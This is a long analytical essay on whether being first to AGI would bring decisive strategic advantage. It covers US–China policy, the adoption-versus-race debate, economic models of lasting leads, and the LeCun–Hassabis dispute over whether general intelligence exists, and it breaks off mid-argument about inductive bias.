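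In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to reach AGI before China. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and a lead mattered because he expected automated researchers to then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. As a military precedent, he cited the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army and lost very few of its own soldiers. He also wanted a long lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could slow down when the work became dangerous, while a lead of two months probably wouldn't leave enough time.

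Five months later the idea reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders before others. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the US military.

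The commission's definition of AGI combines two thresholds. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most writers would call the second threshold superintelligence. The distinction matters because an AI that merely matched a competent professional might raise a country's output enormously without giving it power over a nuclear-armed rival.

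In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, replied to the commission. They accept most of its premises but reject its programme. They agree that sole possession of superintelligence might give a state a "strategic monopoly", their term for complete dominance that overturns even nuclear deterrence. But they think rivals would understand this too and act to prevent it. China could see a giant computing compound from space, then hack it, bribe its staff or, in the extreme case, bomb it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They therefore warn against the race the commission recommends, although they share its belief about what is at stake.

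### Civil and military ability in one system

A company that trains a model to write and debug software also gets a model that can find security holes. The same knowledge of biology that helps a vaccine designer could help someone make a pathogen. For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the usual comparison of AI with electricity is too mild, and compare it instead with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They think superintelligence would speed up all later military research and would therefore be more valuable than any single weapon. The results might include a cyberweapon that disables a country's infrastructure, a working missile shield, or a "transparent ocean" in which missile submarines can't hide.

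Superhuman chess programs did not change the balance of power. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero overtook the best conventional engine twenty years later, but being able to plan an attack on a king's position did not enable either program to plan a supply convoy.

No country's power depends on chess, but some narrow machines have mattered in war. Good worked with Colossus, a British machine that did little except help break one German cipher, yet this let the Allies read messages between the German high command and its generals. A narrow AI that reliably located submarines would alarm a defence ministry far more than a broad one that was good at office work. A strategic advantage therefore doesn't require generality. Generality attracts governments because they don't have to guess in advance which ability will be decisive, or pay for each one separately.

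Another weakness is that many items on the list of future weapons need hardware as well as intelligence. AI might design a better network of undersea sensors in a week, but a navy would still have to manufacture it and lay it across an ocean. The argument is strongest for hacking, which needs much less equipment. Hacking is also the military ability the US government singled out when it wrote rules for frontier models in 2026.

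### Copying scarce experts

Copying a trained model takes a few hours at most, whereas raising and educating a physicist takes about 25 years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe capable AI agents as a way of turning capital into labour. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which in raw working time equals a million human researchers. They suppose that progress might speed up only tenfold, which leaves ample room for bottlenecks but would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

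Anyone can copy a narrow program too, but a million copies of a chess engine can only play chess. The owner of a general model could put the same copies to work on cryptography one month and drug design the next. This matters most in fields where a country has only a few dozen specialists and can't train more in time for a crisis.

Duplicating a model's weights costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect a nation's power to depend on its stock of chips as well as on the quality of its AI. A country with the best model but few chips could run only a small number of copies. Identical copies also share blind spots, so 10,000 of them reviewing a design may catch fewer mistakes than a much smaller group of people with different training. Laboratory work and hospital trials would also slow the copies' progress, as slow experiments do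 in AI research.

Copying also makes the advantage easier to lose, because a spy could in principle steal the weights of a model that replaces 10,000 researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want companies to guard weights much more closely, and governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium.

### Leads that compound

In most industries a six-month lead is worth having but rarely crushes anyone. Strategists think AI could be different because progress itself may accelerate. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and that capability doubles every d months. Then

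leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every 12 months, a developer six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If both start doubling every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. If capability means software efficiency, the leader could then get 64 times as much work out of the same number of chips. This is why Bostrom's answer depended on speed, and why strategists pay so much attention to research automation.

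The formula also implies that the advantage might be brief. Once the leader's progress slows, the follower catches up within six months, or sooner if it steals or imitates the leader's work. A leader that wanted lasting dominance would have to use its advantage before then. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a first-mover advantage could persist for years or even indefinitely, but whether leads last is one of the main points in dispute.

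The closest historical test counts against the idea that a technological lead automatically brings dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that even Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union in this period. American leaders did not launch them, and the monopoly ended. The country had few bombs at first, and its leaders had strong moral and political reasons not to use them. Someone who believes in decisive advantage could reply that superintelligence might disarm a rival without killing millions of people, so leaders would be more tempted to use it.

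Disarming a nuclear power would still be very hard. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea and an AI gives its enemy a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 95% each, it rises only to about 60%. One surviving submarine can destroy many cities, so an attacker would need near-perfect performance on its first attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish disarming a nuclear power from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can coerce its rivals in every way short of threatening their nuclear forces. Subnuclear dominance seems a much more plausible reward for a temporary lead.

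Their own proposal, deterrence by sabotage, has a related difficulty. It works best if each side can tell when the other has crossed a line, which is hard to do here. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much AI had sped up the company's progress. A foreign intelligence agency would know less and might have to decide faster. It could miss the decisive step or attack a data centre that was only running chatbots.

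Racing may also make a lead worthless. A lead benefits a government or company only if it can control the system, a condition Good stated in 1965. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials who see falling behind as intolerable would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

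### The commercial case

Several leading companies describe their purpose in terms of general capability. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. DeepMind's founders set out to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would pursue "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Anthropic prefers to talk about helping the world through the transition to "transformative AI". Such statements help companies recruit and raise money, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do if a narrower product were more profitable.

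The economics give a sturdier reason. Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale, and the developer can spread it over every market the model serves. If F is the cost of building the model, mᵢ is what it earns in market i after running costs, and aᵢ is the cost of adapting it to that market, the project makes money when

Σ(mᵢ − aᵢ) > F

Suppose a model costs $500 million to build. Adapting it to each of 100 markets costs another $10 million, and each market brings in $30 million in revenue. After adaptation costs, the markets together contribute $2 billion, four times the cost of building the model. If the developer sold it in only one market, it would lose $480 million. To make a profit, a narrow product for that market would have to cost less than $30 million to develop, even if it needed no adaptation.

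The largest possible market for AI is human work itself, which OpenAI uses as the yardstick in its definition of AGI. Workers' pay makes up roughly half of world output, and tasks that account for 1% of that pay are worth more than $500 billion a year. No developer could collect the whole sum, because customers adopt AI partly to save money, but even a modest fraction would justify far more spending than a better spelling checker would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observe that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". In that sense, private investors began funding the commission's programme before Congress had considered it.

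The calculation could fail for two reasons. First, adaptation may cost far more than $10 million in fields such as medicine, where a company has to run trials, satisfy regulators and accept liability. Second, if several companies sell general models of similar quality, customers can switch between them, and prices may fall towards running costs before any company has recovered F. Companies respond by trying to have the best model, since customers will pay extra for it until a rival overtakes it. The result looks much like the strategists' race, except that a company can do well in second place, as several cloud-computing firms have, whereas second place may be worth little in Bostrom's scenario.

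### What American policy is aiming at

Few official American texts use the strategists' vocabulary. Besides the commission's 2024 list, the clearest exception is a provision of the 2026 defence authorisation act, enacted in December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), it requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to study whether adversaries are pursuing them. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S2604* (2025), would have called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final law calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and, as the legal publication Lawfare points out, does not define AGI. The committee must report by 31 January 2027, and its planning and study fall far short of a Manhattan Project.

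The commission has also changed its emphasis. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that the top proposal in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft. In March 2026, the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) still described a contest that would shape the balance of power for decades, but it focused on how China's open models and factories strengthen each other. The November 2026 annual report focused on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

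Presidential documents use the language of leadership and dominance. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compares it to the space race. At the launch, President Trump said America had started the AI race and would win it, CIO Dive reported. Yet neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the introduction or in the full list of measures in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

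The plan also differs from Bostrom on how the race would be won. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, much as a dominant operating system attracts software and users. It calls for American companies to release open models and to export chips, models and applications together to allies. A government that expected one model to confer world domination would be unlikely to encourage companies to give models away. The plan does contain measures that fit the strategists' view, such as tighter enforcement of chip export controls and tests of whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But a government could want these measures without believing in a final sprint to AGI.

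In 2026, the Trump administration's security concerns conflicted with its wish to stay ahead in AI. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate inside the administration over models that could accelerate cyberattacks. On 21 May, Trump abandoned the signing of an order, saying he did not want to hinder the American lead, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* asks officials to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement.

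The order mentions "global AI dominance" but never general intelligence, and it covers models based on a narrow test. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered using a classified assessment of its cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled at law, medicine and physics could fall outside the scheme if it were poor at hacking. Officials were responding to one dangerous ability that came as part of a general product, which supports the claim that civil and military abilities arrive together. The order is little evidence of whether they believe in a decisive advantage.

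At a hearing on 11 June, members of Congress from both parties backed keeping the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). The next day the Commerce Department took a much harder line than the order had, using national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

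Here the government treated access to a general-purpose product somewhat as it would treat access to a weapon design. But Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records that it withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In a statement reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product ends up with the wrong users. A government that thought these models gave a decisive strategic advantage would probably not have allowed one back on sale worldwide after less than three weeks.

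## The view that adoption matters more than reaching general capability first

A country could build the best AI in the world and still gain less from it than a rival that puts slightly worse AI into every factory, hospital and ministry. Some political scientists, computer scientists and former officials expect this outcome, and think racing to AGI is the wrong goal. They cite the history of electricity and computers, and how closely followers in AI have kept up with the leaders.

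### General-purpose technologies and national power

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for decades and prompts people to invent other things that depend on it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. "General" here describes how widely a technology is used, while in AGI it describes the range of tasks a single system can do. An electric motor can only turn a shaft, but almost every industry had machines that could be driven that way. Narrow AI systems could transform an economy in the same way, even if each did only one job.

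The benefits of such technologies tend to come late. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, factory owners had replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required new buildings and engineers who knew how to plan them.

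Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applied this history to the rise and fall of great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country's rise depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than on inventing the newest technologies and dominating the industries that make them, which are the usual explanations. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by schools that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but computers spread more widely in the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

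Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample, and the United States had other advantages, including a huge domestic market and plenty of land. The theory is about economic growth over decades, so it is of little use for judging a technology that might shift the military balance within a year. It also doesn't automatically favour China, since Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

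### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will decide how AI is used, and that its largest effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

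Proponents of this view separate three steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as the language model. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is the decision to use the product, and organisations then have to adapt to it. A partner at a law firm, for example, might start using a drafting tool within a week. The firm would need much longer to change how it trains junior lawyers and bills clients, and the courts would need even longer to settle who is responsible for a mistake.

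Different things limit the speed of invention, product development and adoption. Inventors depend on experiments and real-world feedback, which is slow and expensive in fields like medicine. Product developers have to make a model reliable, and a tool that succeeds nine times out of ten may be useless for payroll. Adoption depends on how fast people learn new habits and how much proof regulators want before they allow AI into dangerous work. More chips help mainly with invention. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, buying more chips isn't enough to speed up the later steps.

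This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to AI's effects. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Passing the bar exam, for example, shows that a model can answer exam questions, which is rarely part of a lawyer's job.

The essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome, but gives no probabilities. According to a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. Coding agents have come closest to this. In an October 2026 interview, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive recalled an outage of Codex, the company's coding agent, that made staff wonder what they would do without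 it. OpenAI's staff adopted it very quickly, though few employers have staff so keen on AI.

### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Software is a good test of these speed limits because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their AI use. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption. Autocomplete raised commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

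Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, reports that the developers started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. The gap was wider for interactive agents alone. According to IT Brew, they increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total usage did not rise. Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which is low enough to make bottlenecks a serious explanation.

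Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the bottleneck in a separate dataset of 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and reviewers sent more code back for revision. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, found that the most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise roles and workplaces. This resembles what happened with the electric motor. Anthropic's customers are not a random sample of employers, however.

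The results are good evidence that the bottlenecks exist, but weaker evidence that they will last for decades. Reviewing code is itself a cognitive task, and Demirer and colleagues measured a period in which people still did much of it. Releases are also a crude measure, because one release can contain a trivial fix or a year's work. App usage may be flat partly because users have no more time than before.

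### Five races instead of one

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND describe the AI competition between the United States and China as five races rather than one in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article.

| Race | What worries Kahl and Mitre | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate, including reaching AGI | The American lead is narrow, and theft or Chinese innovation could erase it | More power and computing for AI companies, export controls and tighter security |
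| To use AI in national security | Procurement is slow, and agencies lack early access to new models | Government and companies develop applications together |
| To use AI in the economy | China leads in factory robots, while Americans fear mass unemployment | Tax credits for industrial AI, and retraining |
| To build the world's AI infrastructure | American firms neglect poorer countries, where China offers cheap systems | Public finance and access to American cloud computing |
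| To the bottom on safety | Competition tempts both sides to cut corners | Crisis exercises and limited cooperation with China |

Only the first of these is a race to general capability, and they think it is the one in which the United States is doing best. They don't want to abandon it, but they think being first might not be decisive if rivals soon get similar models and use them better. The fifth race differs from the others because both countries do best by staying out of it, which becomes harder the more they believe in a single finish line.

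In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building businesses in China, rejects the idea that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks that AI will keep improving without any point at which one side has won, and that good models are becoming a cheap commodity. He writes that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year performed within a few per cent of the best American models at about a tenth of the price. He also writes that security accreditation for a new model can take the Pentagon more than 12 months, and that American forces reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. If so, a lead of a few months in developing a model would have disappeared before the military could use that model.

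Graylin compares the two countries to hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating, while either can catch a hare alone. In this analogy, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China is collecting hares by putting AI to work. But the analogy takes for granted that no country can build superintelligence alone, and those who favour racing believe that one can.

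Some of his evidence also doesn't measure adoption. He notes that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies tracked by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, but that ranking counts highly cited research papers. China's 54% share of the world's new industrial robots is much more relevant. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* makes a very similar case with many of the same figures, so it adds little independent support.

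### What China says it wants

China's main policy for spreading AI is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in an August 2025 document. It covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% in these areas by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and China to become an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The targets concern use, so China could in principle meet them with models well behind the frontier. The document does not make clear how officials should measure the penetration rate.

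China does have some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so it is unclear whether the Politburo meant AGI. Company leaders have been clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, and that September he described it as a step towards superintelligence.

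The government's handling of chips suggests that it is not rushing to reach AGI first, though. Graylin writes that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying any, and that none had apparently been sold by the spring of 2026. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a year or two would probably want every chip it could get. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long contest in which building its own chip industry matters more than getting Nvidia's chips now. So China seems to have a state policy centred on adoption, while several of its companies are openly trying to build AGI.

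### How far behind are the followers?

The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are now Chinese, so their lag behind the frontier is a fair measure of how long an American lead lasts. Graylin puts the lag at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, but doesn't explain how he measured it. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Public comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer than leaderboards show.

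Even a short lag could matter if progress sped up, because the same few months would then mean a much larger gap in capability. Followers have kept up with the pace of progress since 2023, but that doesn't show they would keep up if research were automated.

Followers catch up partly by reading published research and partly by "distillation", training a model on the answers of a better one. According to 龙玥 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said in July 2026 that this wasn't among his ten biggest worries, because revenue from running models for customers would pay for training new ones. If he is right, customers finance the race to the frontier, which makes it hard to separate from adoption.

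### When would an early lead become permanent?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, builds this link into a mathematical model. It has a leading and a following bloc, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they deploy it (z) and in their hardware. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. After that, if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows:

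rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = λ_z z + ρx

A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself, as the follower copies the leader or the leader runs out of new places to use AI. β is how much the leader learns from wider deployment, and ρ is how much better AI increases deployment. If both λs are negative, the follower catches up only when

λₓλ_z > βρ

Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at 20% a year, so that the left side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the right side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the right side is 0.09 and the lead grows indefinitely, even though the follower keeps copying. When hardware is scarce, a similar loop can run through income, because the richer bloc buys more chips, deploys more AI and learns more from it. If λₓ is positive, better AI directly helps to build better AI, as in an intelligence explosion, and the gap grows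 whatever the other values are.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and the blocs converged in only about 20% of them. In 39% to 62% of simulations, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of these cases. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

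These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five-eighths of the simulations had an intelligence explosion built in. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that companies can deploy it reliably, which removes the human bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues measured. In an appendix, Sytsma shows that a lasting lead is still possible when AI replaces labour imperfectly.

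Without an intelligence explosion, deployment and reinvestment decide who wins, much as Ding would expect, and a follower has time to respond. Sytsma simulated a follower introducing a package of measures, including tight controls on advanced chips, once the leader is five times as rich. At medium strength, the package prevented 68% of the 100-fold gaps that arose without an intelligence explosion, but only 6% of those that arose with one. So the adoption view depends heavily on how far AI can automate AI research.

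### Could AI carry out its own adoption?

A system able to do most jobs could do much of the work that has slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. It could connect itself to a company's old databases, write the training manual, check its own output and answer the staff's questions at any hour. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or persuade its owner to rebuild. If adoption is slow because it takes skilled labour, and AI supplies that labour, the forty-year delay with electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted.

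In the Cheeky Pint interview, Altman gives the example of serious flaws that AI had recently found in software written in PHP, a language behind many websites. He expects engineers to redesign routers, operating systems and applications rather than keep patching them, which he says would have seemed insane two years earlier because there was too much code to write. Adoption may not depend on existing companies changing, because a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start and take their customers, as online shops took customers from many high-street chains.

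But some delays have causes other than a shortage of labour. A hospital may have to wait for the results of a two-year trial however many AI doctors it could employ, and someone with legal authority has to approve a new drug or a bank's accounts. Trust takes time to earn, especially where mistakes are rare but disastrous. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may also resist adoption, and voters may take their side. Governments can shorten many of these delays under enough pressure. In a war, for example, officials might quickly waive the Pentagon's year-long accreditation requirement.

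The strongest objection to the adoption view is that some dangerous uses of AI hardly require adoption. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms, and an intelligence agency can use a hacking system without reorganising the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits on adoption may apply to most of the economy but not to the few organisations that the strategists worry about. Those organisations would still need chips, electricity and money, and a company would probably struggle to fund this work for long without customers.

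### Altman's case against a single superintelligence

Someone who thinks one developer could win might still not want that outcome. In the October 2026 interview, Altman said he would "much rather" have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one vastly superior mind (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future*). He thinks society is robust because many people work together and keep one another in check. He used to worry that AI would lead to one centralised mind, but now sees more promise in teams of agents that check and compete with each other.

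A trillion AIs would not necessarily be independent of one another. If they were all copies of one model, they would share its flaws, and the company that controlled its weights could change them all at once. The checks Altman values depend on how many developers and owners there are, and a monopoly could run a trillion agents. He also has a commercial interest in the future he prefers, because OpenAI hopes to sell agents to everyone.

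Altman seems to object to the monopoly too. Earlier that month he told employees about three possible ways to handle superintelligence, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which draws on a report in The Information. Countries could set up an international regulator like the one for nuclear energy, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. He favoured the regulator and opposed the third option, but said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors while everyone tried to reach an agreement.

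## The view that all intelligence is specialised

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, thinks the race for general capability has no end point because general intelligence does not exist. In his view, people are specialised but wrongly believe their intelligence is general, and AI should specialise too. This goes further than the adoption view, whose supporters mostly accept that AGI is a sensible goal and doubt only that reaching it first would be decisive. LeCun and his co-authors base their case on the limits of human ability, a count of all possible tasks and a theorem about learning.

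### LeCun's claim and Hassabis's reply

In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called the term AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", and said his group at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in late 2025, shortly before he left Meta, that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", and called people who expect AGI within a year or two delusional.

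LeCun's favourite example is chess. A good player has to look ahead through more branches of play than human memory can hold. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They also cite Moravec's paradox, that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Walking feels simple because evolution prepared people for it. On this view, our sense of which abilities are basic reflects the history of our species.

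Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

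Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are not general in either sense. Even if a brain could imitate a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention would let it handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The researchers think people feel they are general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Both standards are hard to use. A home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine, since it could run any program if someone kept adding memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. No physical system could handle every possible problem, so a definition that requires this excludes everything. Most people who talk about AGI mean competence across the range of things people do, which falls between these two standards. Hassabis's point about inventing chess supports generality in this middle sense better than his point about Turing machines,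 because the same kind of brain has learned to track animals, invent games and design aircraft.

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about the state of the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it. The Decoder reports that he has also said AGI is possible within five years. A person can therefore agree with LeCun about the limits of large language models and still think general intelligence is a sensible goal.

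### Counting the possible tasks

LeCun supports his claim about blind spots by counting. Suppose a bank decides whether to lend money by asking five yes-or-no questions. There are 2^5, or 32, possible sets of answers, and a lending rule has to say yes or no to each of them. The number of different rules is therefore 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. A sixth question would raise it to 2^64, about 18 billion billion. In general, n yes-or-no inputs allow

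2^(2^n)

different rules.

LeCun applies this to eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, a visual task such as "is there a cat?" is a rule that gives a yes or no for every pattern of a million signals. The number of such rules is 2 raised to a power that is 301,030 digits long. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, describing the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. That exponent has only 16 digits. Even if every possible brain performed a different visual task, together they would cover a vanishingly small fraction of the tasks.

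The arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than LeCun needs. Almost all the rules in the count are patternless lists of answers. Under one such rule, a photograph might be classed as "cat", then as "no cat" after one dot is changed, and as "cat" again after a second dot is changed. Nobody has any use for such a rule, and a machine could generally do no better than store the whole list. The count also does not distinguish broad systems from narrow ones. A human brain, a frontier model and a chess engine each cover a negligible share of all possible rules, even though the brain can do thousands of useful jobs and the chess engine only one. So the argument disproves universal intelligence only in the strictest sense, which Hassabis had not defended.

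### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The paper's mathematical case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, a family of results from the 1990s. One of these, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, is that all methods of learning from examples have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen, if every possible problem counts equally. For yes-or-no problems, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives this average as 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

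To see why, suppose a program in the bank example has seen the correct decision for 20 of the 32 sets of answers. Twelve remain, so 2^12, or 4,096, lending rules agree with everything it has seen. For any one of the remaining sets, 2,048 of those rules give yes and 2,048 give no. Whatever the program guesses, and however it arrives at its guess, the guess matches exactly half of the rules.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general statement by the same kind of counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen m inputs, then k^(n−m) rules fit the evidence. At any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of these rules give each possible answer, so each answer is correct under exactly 1/k of them. A learner can do better than chance only if it starts with a preference for some rules over others,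 called an inductive bias.

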